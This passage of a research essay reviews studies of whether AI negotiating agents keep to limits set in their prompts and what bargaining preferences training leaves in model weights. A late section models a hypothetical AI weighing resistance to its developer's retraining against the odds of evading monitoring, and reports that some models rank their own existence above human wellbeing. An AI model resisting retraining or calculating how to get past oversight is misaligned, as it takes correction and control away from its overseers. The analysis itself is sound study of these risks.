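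The same convenience makes Schelling's tactic harder to use. A seller who knows that the user can revise the instructions in seconds has little reason to treat $1.80 as final. The user would have to lock the instructions and prove to the seller that they were locked, which is a separate technical problem.

A mandate is still evidence about the limit behind it. If the piano seller always tells her agents a figure 10 above her own, a buyer who knows this and learns that the agent's limit is 80 can work out that hers is 70. Some agents also know things their principals don't. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) models an uninformed principal whose agent has private information about what an agreement would cost. One application is division managers who bargain for a firm. Examining such an agent could reveal more about the firm's real limit than reading the agent's mandate.

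An AI agent could be in a similar position if its user gave it access to emails or accounts. If the piano seller had told a friend in a message that she would take 70, the agent could then read that message, regardless of its mandate. To keep the figure from someone who can examine the agent, she has to keep it out of everything the agent can read.

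## Do AI negotiators follow the limits they are given at run time?

A user can give an agent a mandate such as "pay no more than $1.80", but the agent might still pay $1.90. Researchers can find out how much the agent's behavior depends on the model and how much on the instructions by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Several groups have done this in thousands of simulated negotiations, and Anthropic has tried it in negotiations over real people's belongings.

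### A tournament between five models

Bergemann and colleagues ran one of these tests as a tournament in their simulator. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both buyer and seller against all five, including a copy of itself. Each of the 25 buyer-seller pairings bargained over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 200 of the products, there was no zone of possible agreement.

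The software drew each limit at random from a range based on the product's price history. For example, a Dyson hair dryer in the catalogue had sold for between $365 and $430. By the study's formulas, the seller's limit could fall anywhere from $219 to $329, and the buyer's anywhere from $146 to $436. A model couldn't have known from what it had learned about hair dryers whether this buyer would pay $150 or $430, so it had to get the limit from its system prompt, which also included an instruction never to accept a deal beyond it.

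The models nearly always kept to their limits. When a deal was possible, every model broke its own limit in fewer than 1 per cent of negotiations. When the two sides' limits did not overlap, any agreement had to break at least one of them. Buyers broke theirs in at most 0.4 per cent of those cases. Among sellers, the rate was zero for o3, 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, 0.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.3 per cent for GPT-4.1.

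In the impossible cases, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sold below their limits only when the buyer was o3. GPT-4.1 did so in 23 of its 200 cases against o3 (11.5 per cent), which account for its entire overall rate of 2.3 per cent, or 23 out of 1,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 19 times. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to pressure from a stronger bargainer. An opponent's offers and messages enter the agent's context alongside its principal's limit, and they can evidently lead the agent to breach it.

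Counting broken limits doesn't capture the opposite mistake, losing a deal that the principal would have welcomed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer, 13.6 per cent of possible deals failed, compared with 2 per cent for o3. These failures don't prove that an agent followed a tighter limit than the one in its prompt, because both sides may have held out for a better price until the tenth and last round.

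The choice of model affected prices much more than it affected whether agents followed their limits. As sellers, o3 took an average of 77 per cent of the surplus in completed deals and DeepSeek-V3 took about 50 per cent. As buyers, o3 took 47 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash took 24 per cent. All the models bargained over the same products, and almost all of their deals stayed within the limits.

### The same product with five different budgets

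A more direct test is to change only the limit in the prompt, keeping the product and model the same. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this with nine models. The seller's prompt gave the product's wholesale cost and forbade any sale below it. The buyer's prompt gave a budget and told the agent to reject any price above it. The study tested each of 50 products (cars, electronics and property) with five budgets, ranging from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost.

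Buyers exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.36 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. No buyer overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price, a limit that is easy to obey. Sellers went below cost at rates from 0.31 per cent for o4-mini to 7.91 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B's rate reached almost 18.5 per cent when the buyer had the lowest budget.

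The model o3 exceeded its budget 2.73 per cent of the time in Zhu's study, but broke its limit as a buyer in only about 0.1 per cent of Bergemann's impossible cases. The weights were presumably the same or nearly so, but almost everything else differed. Bergemann's prompt makes the agent calculate its gain before each decision, and the software records every offer and acceptance. Zhu's prompt gives the budget rule in one line, and a second model, GPT-4o, reads the conversation to judge whether the two sides have agreed. Some of the difference may therefore come from GPT-4o's judgements. The rest would come from the context and scaffold changing how firmly the same model keeps to its limit.

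The budget also affected buyers when it shouldn't have. Zhu and colleagues told every buyer to get the lowest possible price, but buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts. The gap between the smallest and largest average discounts was nearly nine percentage points. Agents with plenty to spend tended to accept the first price within their budget.

When the budget was generous, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the retail price, even though the buyers' prompts in this study included both figures. Suppose a user gives an agent a budget of $2.40 for a bag of rice that the shop sells for $2.00. A sensible limit is about $2.00, because the user can always go to the shop. The agents failed to take account of this outside option, but their purchases don't count as violations because they stayed within their mandates.

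### Refusing a bad price and ending the talks

When two language models bargain, it can be hard to tell whether one did badly or the other did well. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of the models with a program. Its test, TERMS-Bench, gives the program a hidden limit and fixed formulas for making, accepting and refusing offers, and a language model puts the program's moves into words. The program never agrees to a price beyond its limit, so if a deal goes through when no price falls within both sides' limits, the agent being tested must have broken its own.

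Each of 13 models faced 600 of these impossible cases. Twelve, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, closed no deals, and Qwen3.6-Plus closed one. Most of the 13 are newer than the models in the two earlier studies, and many reasoned at their highest available setting. Even so, zero in 600 is consistent with a true rate of up to about half a per cent. A program that follows formulas, even one with an aggressive setting, may also be easier to resist than o3.

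Completed deals don't reveal every broken limit. Z.AI's GLM-5.1 closed none of the impossible deals, but Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes breached its reservation value in those cases. Presumably it made offers beyond its limit that the program turned down. For example, a buyer with a limit of $50 might offer $53 to a seller who needs $55. The offer fails and nobody loses money, but a seller who needed only $52 would have accepted it.

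An agent can also refuse every bad price without ending the talks. Zhang and colleagues separately measured how often each agent recognised that no deal was possible and ended the talks, and models differed on this too. Some buyers in Zhu's study kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the software stopped them at 30 rounds. This happened most with weaker models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. Such a buyer has broken no limit, but its principal still pays for the extra rounds and might miss another offer in the meantime.

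### When the agent has to work out its own limit

Businesses often know their costs and expected sales but have no single figure to use as a limit. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied this situation with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A manufacturer and a retailer negotiate how many units the retailer orders and how much it pays in total. Each unit costs $30 to make and retails for $60. Only the retailer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. Each agent's prompt included the payoff formulas and an instruction to refuse any contract that would lose money, but not the worst payment the agent could accept.

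For an order of 80 units, the manufacturer's limit is 80 × $30, or $2,400. The retailer's limit is harder to calculate because the retailer might not sell all 80 units. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, the retailer can expect to sell about 76 units, for revenue of about $4,560. A retailer that multiplies 80 by $60 will think its limit is $4,800, so it might agree to pay $4,700 and lose about $140 on average.

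In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The three companies' flagship models never signed a contract that would lose money for either side. Their mid-tier models did so in 0.6 per cent of negotiations, and the cheapest and oldest tier did so in 19.2 per cent. Most of the failures in that last tier came from GPT-4o-mini (36.2 per cent) and Qwen2.5-14B (20 per cent), the only two models in the study that don't reason at length before answering. They are also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of age.

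In 109 of the 138 losses that Liang and Xu classified, the retailer had agreed to pay more than the goods could be expected to earn. They suggest that the retailer lost more often because its calculation is harder. They can't tell from these results whether an agent got the calculation wrong, failed to check the contract or ignored the instruction to refuse it.

For GPT-4o-mini, the other experiments offer a clue, because three of the studies tested it:

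| Test of GPT-4o-mini | What the prompt supplied | Deals that broke the limit or lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, as buyer | A budget | 0.36% |
| Zhu and colleagues, as seller | The wholesale cost | 1.79% |
| Zhang and colleagues, simple price bargaining | A reservation value | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, business version | Resale value, costs and order size | 32.6% |
| Liang and Xu | Prices, costs and a demand forecast | 36.2% |

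The studies use different games and different ways of counting. Zhang's 32.6 per cent, for example, is probably a share of completed deals, while Liang and Xu count a loss to either side. The contrast is still large, since GPT-4o-mini almost never broke a limit it could read in its prompt but often signed losing deals when it had to work the limit out. Those deals are therefore more likely to come from bad arithmetic than from ignoring the limit. Liang and Xu recommend checking each contract's profit automatically before such agents can sign, which would move the calculation from the model to the scaffold.

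The flagship models achieved their perfect record when bargaining with copies of themselves. Liang and Xu also ran 1,440 negotiations between flagship models from different companies. Three ended in contracts that would lose money, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller.

Their experiment also shows how far a prompt can shift the price within the agents' limits. The prompts told each agent how much both sides would lose by waiting another round. The buyer got 71 per cent of the surplus on average when it was more patient than the seller, and 40 per cent when the seller was much more patient. The theory predicts a larger difference, with the buyer's share falling from 91 per cent to 13 per cent. As in Rubinstein's model, patience affects how the surplus is split but not the worst deal that either side should accept.

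Liang and Xu attribute 90 per cent of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but all the factors in their analysis together explained only about 15 per cent of the total variation. Some of the rest came from which company developed the model. When each model negotiated against itself with the same prompts, buyers averaged 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's.

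### Instructions from real people

All of these buyers and sellers were invented, but those in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) were 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. In December 2025 Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agents' system prompts. For a week the agents advertised and haggled on Slack, the company's messaging system, and the employees could not intervene.

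Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Agents in one of the all-Opus markets made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged their goods according to those deals.

The same people and instructions appeared in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare results when only the model changed. One employee's broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent, and for $65 to the same buyer when Opus was. Across 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but they may be somewhat overstated if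 Opus agents were also better at spotting good opportunities.

Anthropic also compared people who had given different instructions. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for each seller's asking and minimum prices, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less. The prices people supplied seem to have mattered more than the bargaining style they asked for.

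Sixty-nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect of style. They were also volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues on a budget the company had promised to pay them afterwards. One asked for an agent that wouldn't come across as "a haggler". People bargaining with strangers over their own money might give very different instructions, and their agents might meet tougher opponents.

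An agent that follows its instructions perfectly can still have the wrong limit if its context leaves out something its principal knows. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already had. He would presumably have paid little for a second one, but the interviews were short and didn't always collect much detail.

*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) finds a larger role for the person giving the instructions. Participants wrote their own prompts for buying and selling agents, and the researchers matched each agent with different counterparts. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. They depended systematically on who had written the prompt, which mattered as much as the information and code the agents shared, and often more. The writer's gender and personality helped predict how well an agent did, although the agent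 had no access to this information. Some people were also better than others at getting an agent to pursue their aims, a skill the researchers call "machine fluency".

Anthropic notes that its own finding is somewhat in tension with this one, but both can be true. Anthropic looked at how aggressive the instructions were, which Claude judged from the interviews. *Agentic Interactions* compares complete prompts, which can differ in many other ways, such as how clearly they explain what the writer wants. Asking an agent to be tough may achieve little even if other parts of the prompt matter a great deal.

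### What a limit in the prompt can prove

Zhu's experiment comes closest to a clean test of whether context can set a limit. The same models, negotiating over the same products, mostly kept to whichever of the five budgets they were given. A single limit fixed in the weights couldn't produce that pattern. Bergemann's results support the same conclusion across a much larger range of products.

Neither experiment rules out limits that come from the weights, because every agent got its limit from its prompt. To find a limit in the weights, researchers would have to give the agent no limit in the prompt and see where it stops. They could tell it to buy rice "at a decent price", hide all market prices, and repeat the negotiation many times. If it kept refusing to go above about the same price, that price would have to come from something the model had learned.

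The prompts in these simulations are also clearer than many real instructions, which may be vague or contradictory. The limits also stayed the same throughout each negotiation. By contrast, Japan's delegation in Washington received new limits during the talks, and an AI agent's user could send new ones at any time. The old limit might then remain in the agent's context next to the new one, and an agent that reliably follows a single limit might follow the wrong one when it sees both.

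Violations show that an agent's effective limit can differ from the one in its prompt, but the violation rate doesn't measure by how much. GPT-4.1 gave way to o3 in 11.5 per cent of the impossible cases. Its effective limit, *r*, might have matched the prompt exactly, with some random lapses, or it might have been several dollars lower, if o3 seldom pushed that far. A researcher could find out by making the agent final offers above and below its stated limit and recording how often it accepted each one.

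Running the same test on two models with identical prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the weights. Bergemann and colleagues found that further training alone could raise or lower a small model's violation rate, so the test would probably find some difference.

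## What bargaining preferences does training leave in the weights?

If an agent's prompt sets its limit, its behavior doesn't reveal where the model would stop without a prompted limit. If training leaves a model with firm preferences about fairness, money or risk, those preferences might largely determine its limit before it reads any instructions. This possibility is the strongest argument against the claim that limits arise mostly at run time.

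### The smallest share a model will accept

Economists test such views with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive amount, but people often turn down low offers. When a model plays the responder, its prompt usually includes the payoff for refusing but no minimum acceptable offer, so the lowest offer the model accepts depends heavily on its training.

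*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) asked four models for the smallest part of $100 they would accept. GPT-4o answered $1 in all 100 runs. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also set lower minimums than human players do, while DeepSeek-V3 did not. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) found that Google's Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer.

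Other researchers have found the opposite. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several earlier studies in which models rejected low offers, much as people do, unless the prompt told them to be purely rational. Models differ so much that both findings could be right. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 small open models. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, while Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 refused nearly all, even though refusing earned them nothing.

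Bin Tareaf also changed the outside option, which is what the responder gets for refusing an offer. Each model received a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, first with an outside option of zero and then with one of 40 points. In the second case, a sensible responder should refuse anything below 40. Only one model, a small one trained to reason before it answers, did so reliably. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more.

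The other models responded partly, wrongly or not at all. Qwen3-14B raised its threshold from 25 to 33. Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10, although refusing had become more attractive. Qwen3-8B still accepted everything, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing. Qwen3-32B had no clear threshold in the ordinary game. In the new version it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which puts its threshold close to the usual human one in the ordinary game. Bin Tareaf calls this a memorised boundary.

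He argues that a threshold is evidence of a preference only if it moves with the incentives. That standard is reasonable for studying what models value, but the most useful threshold for predicting a limit is one that comes from training and doesn't change with the outside option. By this measure, the least capable bargainers' limits depend most on their weights. All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and only one was trained to reason, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models. GPT-4o's $1 threshold is what one would expect if the model simply took from its prompt that refusing pays nothing.

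### How far a prompt moves the threshold

Default thresholds also shift when the prompt changes. Wang and colleagues gave each model 14 different personas, which varied its gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation but not the money at stake. When the models played the responder, the personas changed the minimum offer they would accept by a statistically significant amount in 52 per cent of comparisons, more than in any other game tested. Asking for a multiple-choice answer instead of a free-form one changed the models' decisions in 55 per cent of comparisons across all the games.

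Some personas hardly change a model's threshold. When splitting sums of 2 to 10 units, Gemma-7B had an average threshold of 1.52 units if Corazzini and colleagues told it that it was a man and 1.46 if they told it that it was a woman.

A single word in the prompt can change how a model bargains if the word bears on the choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other must accept the split. Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46 per cent on average with no persona, 49 per cent when the prompt described it as generous and 22 per cent when the prompt described it as selfish. The researchers then found a pattern in the model's activations that separated the generous condition from the selfish one. Strengthening or weakening that pattern, with no persona in the prompt,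 also changed the lowest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game.

Llama's weights seem to contain something like a general setting for generosity, which affects several games. Training determines the default, but a word in the prompt can change the setting a lot.

### How a trained taste combines with an outside option

Suppose that training did leave a fixed taste for fairness, which no persona could change. It still wouldn't fix the limit. Corazzini and colleagues use a standard formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If a player gets *x* and the other player gets a larger amount *y*, the first player values the result at

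*x* − α(*y* − *x*)

where α measures how much the player dislikes getting less than the other. In typical experiments, estimates of α for people range from about 0.6 to 1.0.

For a pot of 100, *y* is 100 − *x*. If walking away is worth *v* to the responder, the lowest acceptable offer is the *x* that makes the two equally good, so *x* − α(100 − 2*x*) = *v*. Solving for *x* gives the limit:

*R* = (*v* + 100α)/(1 + 2α)

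| Dislike of getting less (α) | Walking away is worth 0 | Worth 20 | Worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Moderate (0.5) | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| Strong (1.0) | 33.3 | 40 | 46.7 |

A responder with no taste for fairness has a limit equal to its outside option, so nobody can work out the limit from its tastes alone. As α rises, the limit depends more on the taste for fairness and less on the outside option. In the bottom row, where α is 1, raising the outside option from 0 to 40 raises the limit by only about 13 points, so someone who knew α could guess the limit fairly well without knowing the outside option.

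A strong trained preference would therefore weaken the claim considerably, but only if it stayed the same across prompts and applied to the deal in question. For example, a model might refuse less than a fair share of a windfall but have no trained standard of fairness for buying a hair dryer for someone else.

### Evidence for stable preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to show that models have stable preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option would appear indifferent between the two events.

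They then tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility for every event. Because the choices vary somewhat from one run to the next, each event *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as *x* pulls ahead. When such a formula predicts a model's choices well, the choices fit together as a single ranking.

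Larger models fitted this pattern better and had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow, including unintended ones, such as a model valuing itself above humans. They also trained one model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios, so training can evidently change these rankings.

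A ranking like this could supply a reservation value. The model's limit would be the price at which it assigns equal utility to "the deal goes through at this price" and "the talks fail". The context would still have to describe both outcomes, as it described the events in the experiment.

### Whether the preferences survive new wording and new roles

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the test on seven newer models, with choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, so the basic finding holds in models from several companies.

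The researchers then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. A model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation for an imaginary competition. The researchers told it that, if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that it had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each writer had been promised.

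Offering the models an outcome they supposedly preferred didn't noticeably improve their entries, which won 51 per cent of the decided comparisons, about what chance would produce. When the prompt simply urged them to make an effort, their entries won 77 per cent of the time, so they were able to write better.

This is good evidence against treating a ranking as a motive. It is weaker evidence about bargaining, because accepting or refusing an offer is a choice between two outcomes, which is much closer to the original test than to writing an essay. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues that fits this distinction. In it, models' preferences showed up in their advice about donations and in what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

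Changing how a choice is posed affects some preferences more than others. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) had models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, then changed the order of the cases, swapped the two patients' positions, or removed the model's memory of its earlier answers. Each change altered some decisions when the patients had different numbers of dependents, but preferences about their other attributes held steady. A bargaining model might likewise be consistent about price but erratic about delivery dates.

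These studies suggest that models have default preferences that are more coherent than one might expect from a machine that imitates text, and that an agent with vague instructions will probably fall back on them. But a prompt can override these preferences, as it did when one word made Llama much less generous, and most bargaining agents will have clear instructions.

### Trade-offs that training put in the weights

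Researchers can also put preferences in the weights deliberately, so they know where the preferences came from. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between two products of one kind. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between two condos that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height, and he cared about each attribute to a set degree.

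The researchers call those degrees attribute weights, which are different from the model's own weights. They drew them at random from −100 to +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. A character scored each option by multiplying every attribute by its attribute weight and adding up the results, and always chose the option with the higher score. The researchers trained the models on 50 of each character's choices, 5,000 in all, without including the numbers behind them.

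When the trained models made new choices on the characters' behalf, the importance they gave to each attribute closely matched the targets, with a correlation of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini (1 would be a perfect match). The prompts named the character and described the options but didn't mention the character's tastes, so those must have come from the models' weights.

The trained models could also report these preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily each attribute counted in Macbeth's decision. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.54 with the importance it actually gave the attributes, and GPT-4o-mini's at 0.50. Versions without this training did little better than chance, so the trained models weren't guessing from what most people like. After the models were also trained to report the preferences of half the characters, the correlation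 for the other half rose to about 0.75.

This is the clearest counterexample to a strong reading of the claim. Fifty choices were enough to store one character's priorities in a model that also held 99 other sets, and the model could partly describe those priorities when asked. The name in the prompt only determined which set the model used.

However, priorities like these don't set a limit on their own. Suppose a developer trained an agent on one tenant's past choices, and it learned that he would pay $200 a month more for each extra point of brightness on a ten-point scale. The tenant is now bargaining over a flat that scores 5. If the best alternative scores 3 and costs $1,000 a month, his limit is $1,400, because two more points are worth $400 to him. If the alternative's rent goes up to $1,200, his limit becomes $1,600. The trade-off stored in the weights is the same in both cases, but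 the agent has to learn the alternative's rent at run time.

### Training a model to haggle

Bergemann and colleagues used the simulator from their tournament to train two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on bargaining itself. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, negotiating with copies of itself (supervised training). They then bargained against GPT-4.1 and received a numerical reward for the results (reinforcement learning). The researchers tested every version against GPT-4.1 and against a model not used in training, o3-mini, in a total of 19,200 negotiations.

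Imitation training made the models much tougher bargainers. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, Qwen3-8B took 22 per cent of the surplus in completed deals before the training and 41 per cent after it. Against o3-mini, its share rose from 11 to 36 per cent. The share roughly doubled in most combinations of model, role and opponent.

After imitation training, the models closed fewer deals in six of the eight combinations. Qwen3-14B fared worst. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, it closed 97 per cent of the possible deals before training and only 49 per cent after. Before training it took 39 per cent of the surplus in the deals it closed, or about 38 per cent averaged across all possible deals. Even if it took 68 per cent afterwards, the top of the range reported for the newly trained sellers, its average would have been about 34 per cent, so its principal would have done better with the softer, original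 version. Only Qwen3-8B as a buyer closed more deals than before, probably because it had been so poor at the start that imitation taught it how to negotiate at all.

Reinforcement learning then undid most of this. As a seller, Qwen3-14B again closed 99 per cent of its possible deals against GPT-4.1. Qwen3-8B's share as a buyer fell to 20 per cent against GPT-4.1 and 12 per cent against o3-mini, about where it had begun. On most measures, the final models were within two percentage points of the originals.

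Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward. A model could earn up to 1.5 points for using the software correctly and making consistent offers, and up to 1 more point for its share of the surplus. Walking away and accepting a deal beyond its own limit both earned no surplus points. Refusing a bad deal therefore scored no better than accepting it, while closing a deal offered a chance of more points.

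The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, changed accordingly in cases where no deal could suit both sides. As a seller, it originally struck a deal in 4 per cent of them. After imitation the rate was 0.5 per cent or less. After reinforcement learning it was 4 per cent against GPT-4.1 and 6.5 per cent against o3-mini. Qwen3-14B's rate as a seller never exceeded 0.25 per cent. All versions of Qwen3-8B received the same sort of prompts, so training alone had changed how firmly the model held to a limit stated in its prompt.

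Before imitation training, the buyer models did badly on cheap goods and better on expensive ones. In the cheapest fifth of cases against o3-mini, Qwen3-8B took 1.8 per cent of the surplus before the training and 31.5 per cent after it. The gap between the cheapest and most expensive fifths shrank from 15–25 percentage points to 7–9, and it also shrank against the unfamiliar opponent. Bergemann and colleagues infer that the models had learned to scale their opening offers and concessions to an item's value, rather than memorising particular prices.

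The inference is plausible, though it rests on results and not on an inspection of what the models had stored. A memorised price would have been little use, since the simulator draws new limits for each negotiation. A rule in the weights such as "open at half your limit" works for both a $20 item and a $2,000 one, because the prompt supplies the limit.

### When the weights should reveal more

That result depends on the training setup. A manufacturer might instead train a sales agent only on its own product, which costs $30 to make. The agent could then earn the same reward by reading the $30 in its prompt or by learning never to sell below $30, because the two rules agree in every training example. If it learned the second rule, a copy of the weights might contain the manufacturer's minimum price.

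Such a floor could also go out of date. If the cost falls to $25, an agent that relies on the floor it memorised may refuse $28 even though its new prompt permits it. A developer can discourage this by varying the cost during training, as Bergemann's simulator does, so that only an agent that reads its prompt will do well. This would help make the agent more reliable and keep its floor secret.

Run-time information can also end up in the weights later. A company might collect its agents' negotiations for a year and use them to train the next version. Each record could include the limit in the prompt, and even if the company deleted that line, the agent's decisions would remain. If an agent bought rice at every price up to $1.80 and refused every higher price, its limit is fairly clear. Plunkett and colleagues didn't train on negotiations, but their models recovered a character's priorities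 from 50 choices without being given the numbers behind them. Anyone who obtained the new weights might learn what the company had been willing to pay last year. Whether that predicts the company's next limit depends on how much its circumstances have changed.

A third case is a refusal that no instruction can override. Suppose training has made a model unwilling to sell a dangerous chemical to an unverified buyer. Like the collector who won't part with a painting, the model would refuse at any price, and the evidence for this would be in its weights. In a negotiation over several items, the refusal would remove some packages from the zone of possible agreement without changing how the limits on the rest are set.

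Some evidence suggests that training has effects of this kind. When Zhou and Ackerman attached a harmful cause to success in their writing competition, some models refused to take part. The entries that models did write for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached, although the prompts asked for good work in both cases. Zhou and Ackerman didn't look for instructions that would have overcome this reluctance, so it isn't known how firm it was.

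### An AI bargaining for itself

The agents discussed so far have all bargained for someone else. An AI system with its own aims would have no principal to give it a mandate, so its bargaining limit should depend more on its weights. In a hypothetical case, training has left a system with a preference for keeping its current aims. Its developer plans to retrain it and offers a compromise in which the system cooperates and the developer preserves some of those aims.

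Suppose full retraining is worth 0 to the system and keeping all its aims is worth 100. If it refuses the compromise, it can try to resist, which subtracts 15 from its payoff whether or not it succeeds. Like that of a state considering war, its limit is its estimated chance of success, *p*, times 100, minus 15. If it puts *p* at 0.6, it will refuse any compromise worth less than 45 to it. If it puts *p* at 0.2, it will accept anything worth more than 5. Its aims and the loss from resisting are the same in both cases.

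Some of the beliefs behind *p* would also be in the weights, such as what the system had learned in training about how developers monitor their models. A person who could read both the aims and this general knowledge would start with a much better guess than an opponent facing a shopping agent. But *p* would also depend on what the system had found out since training, such as whether it was running on a closely watched server or whether an earlier attempt had failed. Those facts would be in its context or stored notes.

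It is unclear how well any of this describes current models. Mazeika and colleagues found that some models ranked their own existence above human wellbeing when asked to choose, but Zhou and Ackerman found that offering models what they ranked highly didn't make them try harder. So a model could give troubling answers to a questionnaire and still accept whatever deal its instructions recommended.

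If a system did have such aims, their strength would determine how much its beliefs affected its bargaining limit. If it was willing to give up some aims for a better chance of keeping the rest, its limit would change with each new piece of evidence about its chances. The limit would stay the same in any context if the system refused every compromise, however poor its chances.

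## What could an opponent learn from the weights alone?

Suppose two restaurants download the same public model to buy rice for them. One tells its agent to pay no more than $1.20 a kilo, and the other sets a limit of $2.40. Their wholesaler downloads the model too, and so has an exact copy of both agents' weights. Anything the wholesaler learns from that copy applies equally to both restaurants, so the wholesaler can't tell from it which one would pay more.

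Information theory puts a number on what the wholesaler is missing. Suppose a restaurant's ceiling is equally likely to be any of eight figures, from $1.00 to $2.40 in steps of 20 cents. Three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would find it, because each answer halves the list. A bit is the information in one such answer, so the wholesaler lacks 3 bits. If restaurants choose the model for reasons unrelated to their ceilings, all eight figures are still equally likely after the wholesaler has studied the weights:

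P(*r* | weights) = P(*r*)

The wholesaler still lacks 3 bits. Better interpretability tools wouldn't help, because the missing information was never in the file.

### When the model gives something away

This argument fails if the ceiling and the model are connected. If only restaurants with the four highest ceilings paid for a larger model, a wholesaler who saw that model could rule out the four lowest ceilings and would need 2 more bits to identify the right one, instead of 3. The wholesaler could do this from the model's name, without studying its weights. Similarly, a seller who badly needed a sale might pick a model with a reputation for closing deals.

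The weights contain information about the ceiling if vague instructions leave the model to its defaults, or if a restaurant has trained the model on its own past purchases. A firm can make its own negotiator by training a public model a little further, which developers call fine-tuning. An opponent who obtains the fine-tuned weights can compare them with the public original.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses such a comparison to select text that could account for the change between the two sets of weights. A different model trained on the selected text became highly accurate at the same task, even when none of the text came from the real training set. An opponent might therefore be able to imitate a restaurant's negotiator without seeing the restaurant's records. *WARP* (2026) tries to recover only the proportions of the training data that came from areas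 such as mathematics, code and web pages.

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) compares what an investigator can learn from different kinds of access to a model. Rane fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, 36 times on 18 public datasets from five domains, including medicine, code and stories. A simple classifier then predicted the domain of each version after training only on versions fine-tuned on other datasets. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 42 per cent of the time with only statistics about the weights, 61 per cent with activations, and 64 per cent with text the model had written.

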